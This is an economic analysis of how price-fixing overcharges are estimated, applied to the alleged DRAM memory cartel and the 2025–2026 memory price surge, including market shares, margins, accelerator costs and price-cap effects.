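The overcharge is the difference between the price buyers paid and the price they would have paid without the conspiracy, often called the but-for price. Finkelstein and Levenbach, in *Regression Estimates of Damages in Price-Fixing Cases*, point out that small errors matter because US law triples the damages.

Nobody can observe the but-for price, so economists estimate it with a regression, a statistical model that relates price to factors such as cost, demand and capacity. Gilbert, in *Testing for Price-Fixing Effects*, describes two main approaches. One is to fit a model to all the data and include a variable that is 1 during the alleged cartel and 0 otherwise. The estimated effect of that variable is the overcharge. The other is to fit the model only to years without collusion, use it to predict the price in the cartel years and subtract the prediction from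 the actual price.

With either method, the estimated overcharge can include price increases from causes that the model omits. Suppose the price equals the cost of production plus 2 for every unit by which demand exceeds supply, where demand means the number of units buyers would want at cost. In a normal year the cost is 10, demand is 105 and the factories make 100 units, so the price is 20. If demand then jumps to 135 and the makers use all of their capacity, which they have expanded to 110 units, the price rises to 60 without any collusion.

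An economist whose model includes only cost would still predict a price of 20, because the cost has not changed. The economist would estimate an overcharge of 40 per unit, or 4,400 on 110 units, although the true overcharge would be zero. A court would triple the estimate to 13,200.

If the makers collude and hold back 5 of their 110 units, the price rises to 70, so the true overcharge is 10.

| What the model includes | Estimated overcharge without collusion | Estimated overcharge with collusion |
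|---|---|---|
| Cost | 40 | 50 |
| Cost, demand and capacity | 0 | 10 |
| Cost, demand and actual output | 0 | 0 |

The last model does not detect the cartel because it controls for output. Given the reduced output of 105 units, it correctly predicts a price of 70. But the case is about whether the defendants withheld output, and controlling for output treats the reduction as if they had not caused it.

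*Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs*, a 2026 engineering paper, cites projections that AI will take about 20% of the world's DRAM wafer output in 2026, and that DDR4 capacity will fall to 25–33% of its early-2025 level by the end of the year. A model of DDR4 prices has to include that fall in capacity. But the plaintiffs allege that memory makers agreed to leave DDR4, so the model also needs an estimate of how much capacity they would have kept if each had decided alone.

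Leaving out demand would be at least as serious a mistake. Average DRAM prices rose by about 27% in the last quarter of 2025 and by more than 50% in the next, according to Yole Group's *The Memory Cycle Rewritten*, so they nearly doubled in six months. Costs can't explain the increase, since *The Kernel's Write* (2026) describes the cost per bit as flat for over a decade, while TechInsights' *$1.6 Trillion in Profit* (2026) reports that it is still falling. In either case, a model based on cost alone would attribute almost the whole increase to collusion.

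*Surfacing Hidden Assumptions In Sample Prediction Method* (2025) stresses that even a good model makes errors, because no economist can include everything that affects a price. Some errors come from the arithmetic. In an expert report on the LCD screen cartel, published by the Department of Justice, the economist modelled the logarithm of the price and warned that simply converting the result back could make the but-for price too low. If actual prices typically differ from the prediction by about 30%, the but-for price will be around 4% too low, and an economist who doesn't correct for this will add the difference to the overcharge.

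### Screens for collusion

Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, distinguishes between discovering a cartel by finding communication between its members and discovering it by noticing its effects on the market. Statistical screens are used to look for those effects. Two common warning signs are prices that vary unusually little and market shares that hardly change, since cartel members often agree on a price and divide up the customers. Screens can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't prove that firms made an agreement.

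A demand shock can hide a cartel from a screen that looks for unusual price variation. Suppose competitive prices would have risen from 20 to 40 to 80, but a cartel adds 10% each time and charges 22, 44 and 88. Relative to their average, these prices vary exactly as much as the competitive ones, so the screen does not flag them.

Falling costs can hide a cartel too. If learning lowers the competitive price of a chip from 100 to 80 while a new cartel adds 10%, buyers see the price fall from 100 to 88 and may not suspect collusion. Something similar may have happened during the old DRAM cartel. Asmat found that the price of the 16-megabit chip rose to as much as 25% above its starting level, but newer chips became cheaper.

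Stable market shares can also look like evidence of collusion when there is none. If three makers have 40%, 35% and 25% of the industry's capacity and all of them sell everything they can make, their shares will stay at those levels without any agreement. Long-term contracts keep shares stable too.

Asmat's test of whether early leaders keep their lead is designed for fast-changing products, but it requires more firms than the industry now has. Three makers can be ranked in only six orders, so order of entry would match output rank perfectly by chance one time in six.

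### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to have estimated how much of the 2025–2026 price rise is due to coordination. Economists who tried to repeat Asmat's comparison would struggle to find suitable outsiders. Smaller Taiwanese companies such as Nanya and Winbond make much of the remaining DDR4, but they gain business when the three large makers leave that market, whether or not the three agreed to leave.

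*SEER* (2026) models the shortage by forecasting memory prices from past prices and dated news reports. Its developers instruct its language model that scarcity sets the price when supply falls short, so even accurate forecasts would not show why supply was scarce.

Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to three weeks in early December. This fall is evidence against makers storing finished chips to push up the price, but not against an agreement to make fewer chips, which would also leave stocks low.

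An estimate would depend heavily on how buyers respond to higher prices. With an elasticity of 1, withholding 10% of output raises the price by about 11%, and the eightfold increase the plaintiffs allege would require a cut of seven-eighths. With an elasticity of 0.2, withholding 10% raises the price by about 69%, and a cut of about a third would be enough for the eightfold increase. Older estimates of the elasticity range from about 1 to 2.3, but they all predate the AI boom. A company building an AI data centre may barely reduce its orders when memory prices rise, because it can't use its far more expensive processors without memory.

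## Market records: shares, prices and profits

Any attempt to separate collusion from demand in the price rise of 2025 and 2026 would start with the figures that market researchers and the companies publish. TrendForce estimates that the world's DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Evertiq, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*, 2026), up 365% from $41.4 billion a year earlier (TrendForce, *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025).

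Most of that growth came from higher prices. Counterpoint Research estimated that shipments grew by only about 4% and the average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). The starting point for the 4% is unclear from press accounts. If it is growth over a year, the average price rose about 4.5-fold. Even if shipments had grown by 20% over the year, the price would have risen almost fourfold.

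### Who sells DRAM and HBM

The shares below are percentages of revenue. They come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), except those for the third quarter of 2026, which 박 reported.

| Company | DRAM, Q2 2025 | DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | 39% | 29% | 64% | 50% |
| Micron | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
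| CXMT | 4% | 9% | none listed | none listed |
| Others | 2% | 3% | none listed | none listed |
| HHI | about 3,110 | about 2,810 | about 4,760 | about 3,910 |

The last row is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, the four largest firms contribute 38² + 29² + 21² + 9² = 2,807, and the small ones add about 5, for a total of about 2,812. A monopoly would score 10,000 and three equal firms 3,333. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

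The market has nevertheless become less concentrated while prices rose sharply. TrendForce figures in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3* put the three makers' share of DRAM revenue at 94.1% in the third quarter of 2021, and their shares alone gave an HHI of 3,200. Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) put their combined share at 91.5% in the third quarter of 2025, and it was 87.1% a year later. High concentration makes an agreement easier to run, as the earlier model showed, but concentration was at least as high when memory was cheap, so it cannot by itself explain why prices rose when they did.

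Revenue shares can also shift because the prices of different products change. SK Hynix fell from 39% of DRAM revenue to 25% within a year, then recovered to 29% in one quarter. It sells more HBM than its rivals, and HBM prices fell in the year to mid-2026 while conventional DRAM became much more expensive, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. SK Hynix could therefore lose revenue share without losing customers, so the swings are poor evidence that the makers were competing for buyers of conventional DRAM.

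Memory makers were clearly competing in HBM. Samsung's HBM share rose from 21% to 33% between the first and second quarters of 2026 as it shipped more of its newest products. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports that Samsung told investors in July that its HBM share could approach its overall DRAM share by the end of the year, while SK Hynix insisted that rivals could not quickly match its lead in quality and manufacturing. Such a jump in Samsung's share would be unlikely if a cartel had divided up HBM customers. But the plaintiffs allege an agreement about conventional DRAM, and companies can compete hard in one product while colluding on another.

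Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix since then. The investment firm Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). Bernstein used Korean export statistics, matching each company to the regions where it packages or makes HBM. Its growth rates imply that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, at about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, whereas Counterpoint put SK Hynix 50% ahead. The reported change of leader could therefore be largely due to the difference between Bernstein's and Counterpoint's methods.

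Counterpoint's public tables list HBM separately from other DRAM but do not list GDDR, or graphics memory, separately. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make almost all GDDR, so its HHI must be at least about 3,333, the value for three firms with equal shares. TSMC is by far the largest supplier of advanced packaging for accelerators, but its accounts combine packaging with other services, so they cannot be used to calculate a comparable share.

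### Contract and spot prices from 2022 to late 2026

TrendForce's price service, DRAMeXchange, publishes a monthly contract price for an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) DDR4 chip. PC makers buy this chip, and the press quotes its price more than any other.

| Month | Contract price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | $3.41 |
| September 2023 | $1.30 |
| July 2024 | $2.10 |
| December 2024 | $1.35 |
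| September 2025 | $6.30 |
| December 2025 | $9.30 |
| September 2026 | $26.00 |
| October 2026 | $27.50 |

The price fell by more than 60% in the slump of 2022 and 2023, recovered a little and then fell again. It stayed at $1.35 until March 2025 and began to rise in April, the start of the quarter in which all three makers announced plans to wind down mainstream DDR4. The timing suggests that the exit affected the price. It doesn't help determine whether the makers planned the exit together, because three separate decisions to stop making the chip would also have made it scarce.

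A gigabyte of this old memory cost $27.50, 81% more than the average gigabyte of DRAM in the third quarter. The most quoted price is therefore a poor guide to what a typical buyer pays. 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) attributes the continued price rise to manufacturers prioritizing server memory and reducing supplies for PCs. It also reports a forecast that Korean makers will cut PC DRAM output by more than 20% in 2027.

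Price increases were slowing by the end of 2026. TrendForce expected contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter, compared with the 90–95% it had forecast for the first. Evertiq says increases slowed because price ceilings in long-term agreements now cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can hardly absorb higher costs. According to 财联社, some memory manufacturers had asked PC customers for increases of 15–20%, but the customers resisted despite the severe shortage, and large orders stalled.

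The spot market weakened first. In November, sellers were cutting spot prices to clear their stock, especially DDR4, while buyers held off, hoping for lower prices, as 서 reported. Contract prices kept rising that month, according to Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026). Some Chinese companies were postponing purchases because memory had become too expensive, according to Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026).

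Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, wrote that manufacturers were still restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce, however, expected total shipments to grow as the makers expanded capacity. Both could be right if Han's sources buy memory for PCs and other consumer products, where supply is shrinking, while cloud companies receive more. If the makers were cutting total shipments by a third or more at record prices, the plaintiffs would have much stronger evidence than anything in their complaint. TrendForce's figures for the third quarter, when revenue rose by 24.5%, show no sign of such a cut.

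TrendForce forecast further quarterly price increases of 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, these increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026.

### HBM and graphics memory

HBM had sold for three to four times the price of conventional DRAM, but by mid-2026 the two were selling at nearly the same price, according to TechInsights. Buyers had settled most of their 2026 HBM prices before conventional DRAM prices surged, the older HBM3E was losing value, and HBM4 arrived late. EconoTimes reports a TrendForce range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte) for HBM4 in 2027, which would restore a large premium over the average DRAM price of late 2026.

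The average DRAM price gives only a rough idea of the effect on graphics cards, because GDDR prices may have risen more or less than the average. At $15.20 per gigabyte, the 16 gigabytes on a card such as Nvidia's RTX 5070 Ti would cost $243. If the average price has risen 4.5-fold in a year, the same memory cost about $54 a year ago. The extra $189 is a quarter of the card's launch price of $749, before the card maker or the shop adds any margin.

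### How 500% and 697% can both be right

LitNews put the alleged price rise at 697%, an almost eightfold increase, and Tom's Hardware put it at 500%, a sixfold increase. In a market where prices double within months, moving the starting date by a few weeks can account for the whole difference. For example, if a chip's price rises from $1.00 to $1.33 and then to $7.97, the increase is 697% measured from the first price and 499% measured from the second.

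The size of the rise in the DDR4 contract price depends even more on the starting date. In October 2026 the price was 1,937% higher than in December 2024, 337% higher than in September 2025 and 196% higher than in December 2025. It was also 9.5 times the price of $2.90 in June 2016, when DRAMeXchange began tracking the chip. That is an increase of 848%, or 8.5 times the original price, although 财联社 calls it a rise of about 9.5 times.

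In *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) compared shop listings from September 2025 and September 2026. Prices for 32-gigabyte kits rose by 363% for DDR5 and 294% for DDR4. They put the increase for a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit at around 483%, from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. The 483% figure matches the upper price, and the lower price gives an increase of 442%.

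Counterpoint found that revenue from DDR memory rose by 500% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue also grows when makers sell more chips, so this figure doesn't confirm the 500% price rise in press reports of the lawsuit.

The overcharge depends on the but-for price, which is what buyers would have paid without an agreement, so none of these percentages measures it. The recorded rise of 697% would take a $1 chip to $7.97. If demand alone would have raised the price to $7, an agreement that took it to $7.97 would have added 14%, but if demand would have raised it only to $3, the agreement would have added 166%.

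### Profits along the supply chain

The companies' results for autumn 2025 show what each earned just before prices rose fastest. Operating margin is the share of revenue left after all running costs, including research and administration, and is lower than gross margin.

| Company | Period | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2025 | 63% |
| TSMC | July–September 2025 | 51% |
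| SK Hynix | July–September 2025 | 47% |
| Micron | June–August 2025 | 32% |
| Samsung's chip division | July–September 2025 | 21% |

Samsung's figure includes its contract manufacturing business, which was losing money, so its memory business earned more than 21%. SK Hynix led the other two because of HBM. Naji and Bilbao estimated in January 2026 that HBM had a gross margin of 55–65%, compared with 25–45% for DRAM in the past. At that point Nvidia and TSMC were still more profitable than any memory maker.

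The price rise lifted memory makers' margins. If costs stay the same, a 4.5-fold price increase raises a gross margin from 45% to 88%. Micron's forecast of 81% for spring 2026 was approaching that level and exceeded Nvidia's gross margin of 73.4% for August to October 2025. TechInsights expects Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Their DRAM businesses would generate about $300 billion in cash after investment in 2026 alone, about 65% more than in the whole previous decade.

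CXMT, the Chinese maker, has the highest published margin, and nobody has accused it of price-fixing. According to 박, it reported a gross margin of 89.53% for the third quarter of 2026 and attributed its results to the shortage, higher prices, larger volumes and lower unit costs. CXMT sells ordinary memory at the market price and was increasing its output, so a firm can earn a margin of almost 90% without restricting supply. A margin of 80% or 90% therefore doesn't show that a firm belongs to a cartel. The comparison doesn't clear the three accused makers, however, because an outsider also benefits when a cartel raises the market price.

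### What HBM wafers earned

The most awkward figures for the defendants concern the wafers they kept using for HBM. SK Hynix had DRAM revenue of $55.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Bernstein estimates that only $7.6 billion of it came from HBM. In January the company was using more than half of its DRAM wafers for HBM. By that estimate, if it was still using half of them for HBM in the third quarter, the other half brought in $47.7 billion, more than six times as much as the HBM half. Even if HBM's share of wafers had fallen to a quarter, a wafer of other DRAM would have brought in about twice as much revenue as a wafer of HBM.

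Bernstein's figure may be too low, since it implies a much smaller SK Hynix than Counterpoint's shares do. Raising HBM revenue to $10 billion would still leave a gap of about 4.5 to one with an even split of wafers. Timing explains part of the gap. In late October 2025 TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026. By then the makers had promised much of their 2026 HBM output, and breaking those promises would have lost them money and, probably, Nvidia's future business.

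A problem with the data signals in SK Hynix's HBM4 delayed Nvidia's approval of the chip. SK Hynix then switched part of its capacity back to conventional DRAM (DDR5 and LPDDR5), according to a June TrendForce report that 권 describes. A firm bound by a secret agreement to keep conventional DRAM scarce would have had reason to leave that capacity idle, so the switch is some evidence that SK Hynix acted independently, though it had already lost the HBM sales and did not give them up to make the switch.

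Whether the remaining gap is suspicious depends on how much buyers cut back when prices rise (the elasticity of demand). With 29% of the market and an elasticity of 1, SK Hynix would gain about 71 cents for every dollar's worth of extra memory it sold, after allowing for the lower price on its other sales. It should then have moved wafers out of HBM as soon as its contracts allowed. With an elasticity of 0.2, the lower price would cost it more than the extra sales brought in, so it would have had a reason to limit supply even without coordinating with its rivals. Long-term contracts with price ceilings weaken that reason.

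### Memory's share of an accelerator's cost

Nvidia does not publish the production cost of each chip, but its gross margin allows a rough estimate. In March 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that a Blackwell GPU would sell for between $30,000 and $40,000. At a gross margin of 73.4%, each GPU costs about $8,000 to $10,600 to produce. The GPU in the GB200 system has 192 gigabytes of HBM3E. If that memory costs about as much per gigabyte as average DRAM did in the third quarter of 2026, it comes to $2,900, which is 27–37% of the production cost and 7–10% of the selling price.

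The estimate is rough because it combines a 2024 price, a 2025 margin and a 2026 memory price, and because Nvidia's margin covers networking equipment and complete systems as well as chips. It is still accurate enough to show that memory is one of the largest costs in an accelerator but a small part of its price.

Memory's share of a GPU's production cost will probably grow. A Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of HBM4, which would cost $6,900 to $12,700 at TrendForce's range for 2027. If the rest of the GPU cost the same as in the Blackwell estimate (about $6,400 in the middle of the price range), memory would make up between half and two-thirds of the total. Rubin's larger processor and package will cost more, so the true share is likely to be lower.

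AI servers also need conventional DRAM, in addition to the HBM in their GPUs. According to 凤凰网's account of a Counterpoint report, each CPU in a Vera Rubin rack has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, almost three times as much as in the previous generation. At the average price, that costs about $23,000. Each CPU serves two GPUs, so the conventional memory adds some $11,400 per GPU, about as much as the HBM. An agreement to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM would therefore have raised the cost of AI servers even if it didn't affect HBM prices.

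### How concentrated accelerators are

Shares of the accelerator market depend heavily on what counts as a sale. Nvidia reported $43.0 billion in revenue from data-centre computing products for August to October 2025. AMD reported $4.3 billion in the third quarter for its whole data-centre segment, which includes ordinary processors. If those were the only two sellers, Nvidia's share based on these figures would be 91%, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would be about 8,350.

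These figures leave out Google's TPU and other custom chips, which their owners mostly use themselves or rent out. Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, reported $6.5 billion in AI revenue for August to October 2025. Adding Broadcom as a third seller lowers Nvidia's share to 80% and the HHI to about 6,600. But Broadcom's revenue reflects what Google pays for a chip, which doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's. If the chips would have sold for three times as much on the open market, custom chips would have a 29% share and Nvidia 64%, and the HHI would fall to about 5,040.

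| What the measure includes | Nvidia's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | 91% | about 8,350 |
| Also custom chips, at Broadcom's revenue | 80% | about 6,600 |
| Also custom chips, at three times Broadcom's revenue | 64% | about 5,040 |

These figures are a year older than the DRAM shares. They overstate AMD's accelerator sales, count some of Broadcom's networking chips as accelerators and leave out custom chips that other companies help to produce. Even so, each version of the figures shows a market far more concentrated than DRAM. Nvidia can dominate the market without an agreement with any other company, and a high market share is not illegal in itself.

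### What protects Nvidia

Nvidia's oldest protection against competitors is its software. It introduced CUDA, a platform for programming GPUs, in 2006, and researchers and companies have been writing code for it ever since. Common tools such as PyTorch hide many of the differences between chips, so an ordinary model may run on other chips with few changes. But engineers still have to tune the slowest parts of a large system for a particular chip, and a customer that switches has to repeat that work and test the results. For a company renting a few dozen GPUs, the cost of switching can easily exceed the saving.

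Networking matters more as models grow, because thousands of accelerators must exchange data while they work on the same model. Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and now sells the links between chips, the switches between servers and the software that manages both. A rival must therefore match the whole system or persuade customers to assemble one from several suppliers' products. Nvidia's networking revenue for August to October 2025 was $8.2 billion, almost twice the revenue of AMD's data-centre segment.

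Nvidia also reserves scarce inputs early. At the end of October 2025 it had about $50 billion in supply commitments covering memory, wafers, packaging and other items, which was more than worldwide spending on DRAM in the third quarter of 2025. A competitor with a good design can still fail to deliver if TSMC's packaging lines and the HBM makers' output are already taken. The commitments also give Nvidia influence over its suppliers. 권 reports that changes to Rubin's production schedule can alter how much HBM each memory maker ships.

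The largest buyers are also turning to Nvidia's competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years. Both companies can afford engineers to adapt their software. Both also kept using Nvidia's chips, which suggests they were adding suppliers rather than leaving Nvidia. The deals still limit what Nvidia can charge such customers. Smaller buyers can benefit by renting TPUs from Google, but they have less power to negotiate.

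TPUs and AMD's accelerators also need HBM. A buyer can leave Nvidia without becoming any less dependent on Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

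## Would lower margins end high prices?

Micron's gross margin reached 87% in June to August 2026, on revenue of $54.2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Had the company charged half as much for the same chips, its gross margin would still have been 74%. A buyer could reasonably conclude that the memory makers should simply charge less. That argument has four premises:

- Prices are high because sellers take large margins.
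- Sellers could accept smaller ones.
- The saving would reach the people who use the chips.
- The makers would go on supplying as much as before.

Micron's accounts show that it could charge less, at least for now, and it has agreed to price ceilings in its long-term agreements with some customers. The other premises are harder to defend while memory is scarce.

### Do large margins cause high prices?

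A margin grows whenever the price rises faster than the cost. SK Hynix's operating margin was minus 39% in the second quarter of 2023, according to TechPowerUp (2023), and above 70% by mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The company had the same two main rivals in both years and presumably wanted to earn as much as it could each time. Buyers had more memory than they needed in 2023 but were competing for scarce supplies in 2026.

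An agreement among the makers could also have raised prices between those dates. The remedy would then be to make them produce more, because charging less for the same output would leave the shortage in place.

### What a smaller memory margin would save

Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000 at a gross margin of 75%. It costs its designer $10,000, including $4,000 for memory. If the memory maker has a 70% margin, that memory costs $1,200 to make. At a 20% margin it would sell for $1,500, which would save the designer $2,500. The effect on the accelerator's price depends on how much of that saving the designer passes on to buyers.

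| Change | Accelerator price | Price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Memory margin falls to 20%, designer keeps the saving | $40,000 | none |
| Memory margin falls to 20%, designer passes on $2,500 | $37,500 | 6.25% |
| Memory margin falls to 20%, designer keeps a 75% margin | $30,000 | 25% |
| Designer's margin falls to 70%, memory price unchanged | $33,333 | 16.7% |
| Designer's margin falls to 20%, memory price unchanged | $12,500 | 68.75% |

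The designer earns $30,000 on each accelerator and the memory maker earns $2,800. To take $2,500 off the price, the designer would only have to cut its margin from 75% to 73.3%, while the memory maker would have to cut its margin from 70% to 20%. The designer has to pay for research and software out of its gross margin, so that margin could not stay at 20% for long.

Real figures give a similar result. By the earlier estimate, a Blackwell GPU contains about $2,900 of memory. If the memory maker earns Micron's 87% margin, cutting it to 20% would lower the price of that memory by about $2,400, or 6–8% of the GPU's price. Micron's margin is a company-wide average, and its margin on HBM may be lower.

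A shortage of the accelerators themselves can raise their price much more. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of Nvidia's H100 rose from about $25,000 to more than $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. That increase is six times the $2,500 in the example, and it happened in a year when SK Hynix lost money. SK Hynix may still have made a profit on HBM, but the price of memory clearly didn't make the H100 expensive.

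Smaller memory margins would save more on a complete server. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack comes with about $11,400 of conventional DRAM, and cutting the margin on that from 87% to 20% would save around $9,500. A PC owner adding memory could save an even larger share of the purchase price. If the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* is a gross margin, memory that Micron sells for $100 costs $12 to make and would sell for $15 at a 20% margin. If the savings reached users, lower margins would therefore cut the price of PC memory by a much larger proportion than the price of an accelerator.

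### Who kept the discount on graphics cards

The graphics card shortage of 2020 to 2022 tested whether such savings reach users. Gamers and cryptocurrency miners wanted far more cards than Nvidia and AMD could supply, but list prices stayed low. Nvidia listed the RTX 3080 at $699, and many people would have paid twice that.

A data analyst writing as driscoll42 collected data on sales of RTX 30 series cards on the resale sites eBay and StockX from the launch in autumn 2020 to early 2021. Resellers sold 49,580 cards for $61.5 million. They made an estimated profit of $15.2 million, and the sites and the payment company PayPal took another $6.8 million. The median RTX 3080 sold for $1,300 on eBay. On average, its reseller made about $449 and eBay and PayPal took about $159, none of which went to Nvidia or the eventual user. TechSpot's *Scalpers sold over 53,000 new Nvidia/AMD cards worth $65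 million* also counts AMD's cards, which brings the resellers' profit to just over $16 million.

About 22% of these resellers had sold only one card, so a good number were probably ordinary customers who had managed to buy a card at the list price and found that someone else would pay more for it.

The gap widened after that. In the first half of March 2021 an RTX 3080 sold for an average of $2,246 on eBay, more than three times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). In mid-September the average was still $1,672.

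Shops also took part of the difference. The American retailer Newegg held draws for the right to buy a card, and one offered an MSI version of the RTX 3080 Ti for $1,770, although Nvidia had launched that model at $1,199. Tom's Hardware noted that the same MSI card averaged $1,914 on eBay. After eBay's cut of about 15%, a winner who resold the card would have received $1,627 and lost money, because companies earlier in the chain had already collected nearly all of the scarcity rent.

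These figures cover cards sold at the market price. People who bought a card at $699 and kept it got the discount, but these sources don't show how many did. The low list price therefore helped some users who were lucky, quick or patient, while other buyers paid the higher price that resulted from scarcity.

Nvidia also tried to separate miners from gamers. In February 2021 it announced a line of mining cards that had no display outputs, which made them useless to gamers. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) puts Nvidia's cryptocurrency revenue in the next four quarters at $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. The September resale prices show that the new cards did not end the shortage. Prices eased when demand fell. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (2023) found that the resale value of graphics cards fell in the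 months before September 2022, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using mining.

Most people who use AI accelerators rent them, and rents also rise when GPUs are scarce. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) studied the rental site vast.ai after miners of a new cryptocurrency, Pearl, started using its cheaper GPUs. The share of those GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median rent rose by 38%. Rents for data-centre GPUs, which the miners mostly didn't use, rose by 15%, so the paper attributes the other 23 percentage points to mining. This assumes that rents for the two kinds of GPU would otherwise have followed the same trend. Either way, the owners had already paid for their hardware and charged more because demand allowed it.

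A cloud company whose machines are all in use would likewise have no reason to lower its rents if its next accelerators cost 6% less. It would have a reason if the lower price let it buy more accelerators, but cutting margins doesn't increase the number for sale.

### What losses did to supply in 2022 and 2023

Memory makers have recently had margins far lower than any critic would ask for. By early 2023 memory prices had fallen more than 50% from their 2022 peak, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple memory chip supplier SK Hynix posts record US$1.4 billion loss*. SK Hynix's revenue fell 38% in the last quarter of 2022, and its operating loss of 1.7 trillion won was its first quarterly loss in a decade. It lost another 2.9 trillion won in the second quarter of 2023, 15% less than in the first, so its losses over the three quarters came to about 8 trillion won.

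SK Hynix had begun to cut back before it posted its first quarterly loss in a decade. In October 2022 it said it would cut the next year's investment by more than half and gradually make fewer of its less profitable products, according to its announcement on TechPowerUp. Bae (2023) reported in *SK Hynix to halve investment after posting first quarterly loss in decade* that the company had invested 19 trillion won in 2022. An SK Hynix manager told Asia Business Daily that the industry's total inventory was at a record high. Micron also reduced new investment and planned to lay off about 10% of its staff, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SK hynix posts first loss in 10 years as memory market struggles*.

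Samsung behaved differently at first. At the end of January 2023, it said it would make no "artificial" production cut that year, according to The Korea Times (2023), although analysts expected output to fall anyway as the company moved equipment and did maintenance. Samsung reversed that decision in April.

TechRadar's *Micron says it's 'trying to help consumers' in RAM crisis* links the later shortage to these cuts, arguing that the makers trimmed production too far and had too little stock when the AI boom came. This is a journalist's judgement, and the article does not estimate how much memory the industry lost. SK Hynix alone cut spending by at least 9.5 trillion won (then about $7.7 billion). That would have paid for between two-fifths and half of a leading DRAM factory, though some of the money would have gone to flash memory.

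The timing only partly fits this explanation. DDR4 was still cheap in March 2025, almost two years after Samsung's cut, so memory was not yet scarce despite the reduced investment. But much of the capacity that the makers didn't start building in 2023 would have been producing by 2025 or 2026. The cuts probably made the shortage worse, but prices could not have risen as they did without a surge in demand.

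The downturn is also an imperfect guide to what a limit on margins would do today. In 2023 the makers cut output because they could not sell what they made. A maker with a 20% gross margin and a queue of customers would keep producing. The risk is that companies would build fewer new factories, which have to earn enough in good years to cover the bad ones. Suppose a company expects a factory to make 100 in a boom and lose 40 in a slump, for a net profit of 60. If it expects a government to take half of the boom's profit and none of the slump's losses, the net profit falls to 10, which may be too little to justify building the factory.

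### When lower margins do mean lower prices

None of this applies to a seller that keeps its price high by leaving capacity idle. Capping such a seller's price can both lower the price and raise output, as the three-firm model showed. Anyone who believes the memory makers are holding back production therefore has good reason to want their margins cut.

The evidence on spare capacity is contradictory. The trade association SEMI wrote to four members of the US cabinet on 1 July that memory producers were "maximally utilizing their existing fabrication facilities". SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026) sets out the industry's case against intervention, and all three accused companies are members of SEMI. Han's October report of restricted shipments suggests that producers did have spare capacity. Micron's unit for PCs and other client devices was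 its only one to ship less memory in the quarter when it reported the 88% margin. That decline could have occurred because Micron's factories were full and it sent more chips to data centres instead, or because it left production lines idle. Only the makers' production records could show whether they had spare capacity.

A price cap on conventional DRAM could reduce its supply, because the makers can use the same wafers for HBM. SK Hynix moved capacity back from HBM in 2026, and it would have had less reason to do so if a government had capped the price of DDR5 at half the market level. To avoid this, a cap would have to cover both products or come with a rule about what the makers produce.

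A moderate limit would harm investment less than a severe one. In the model, new capacity pays for itself at any price above 25, so a cap of 30 would keep the price well below the scarcity level of 55 and still cover the cost of a new factory. DRAM makers kept expanding in the past with much lower margins than today's. But a regulator would need reliable figures for costs that the makers keep secret in order to choose such a cap, and the makers would have to trust it not to lower the cap after they had built the factory.

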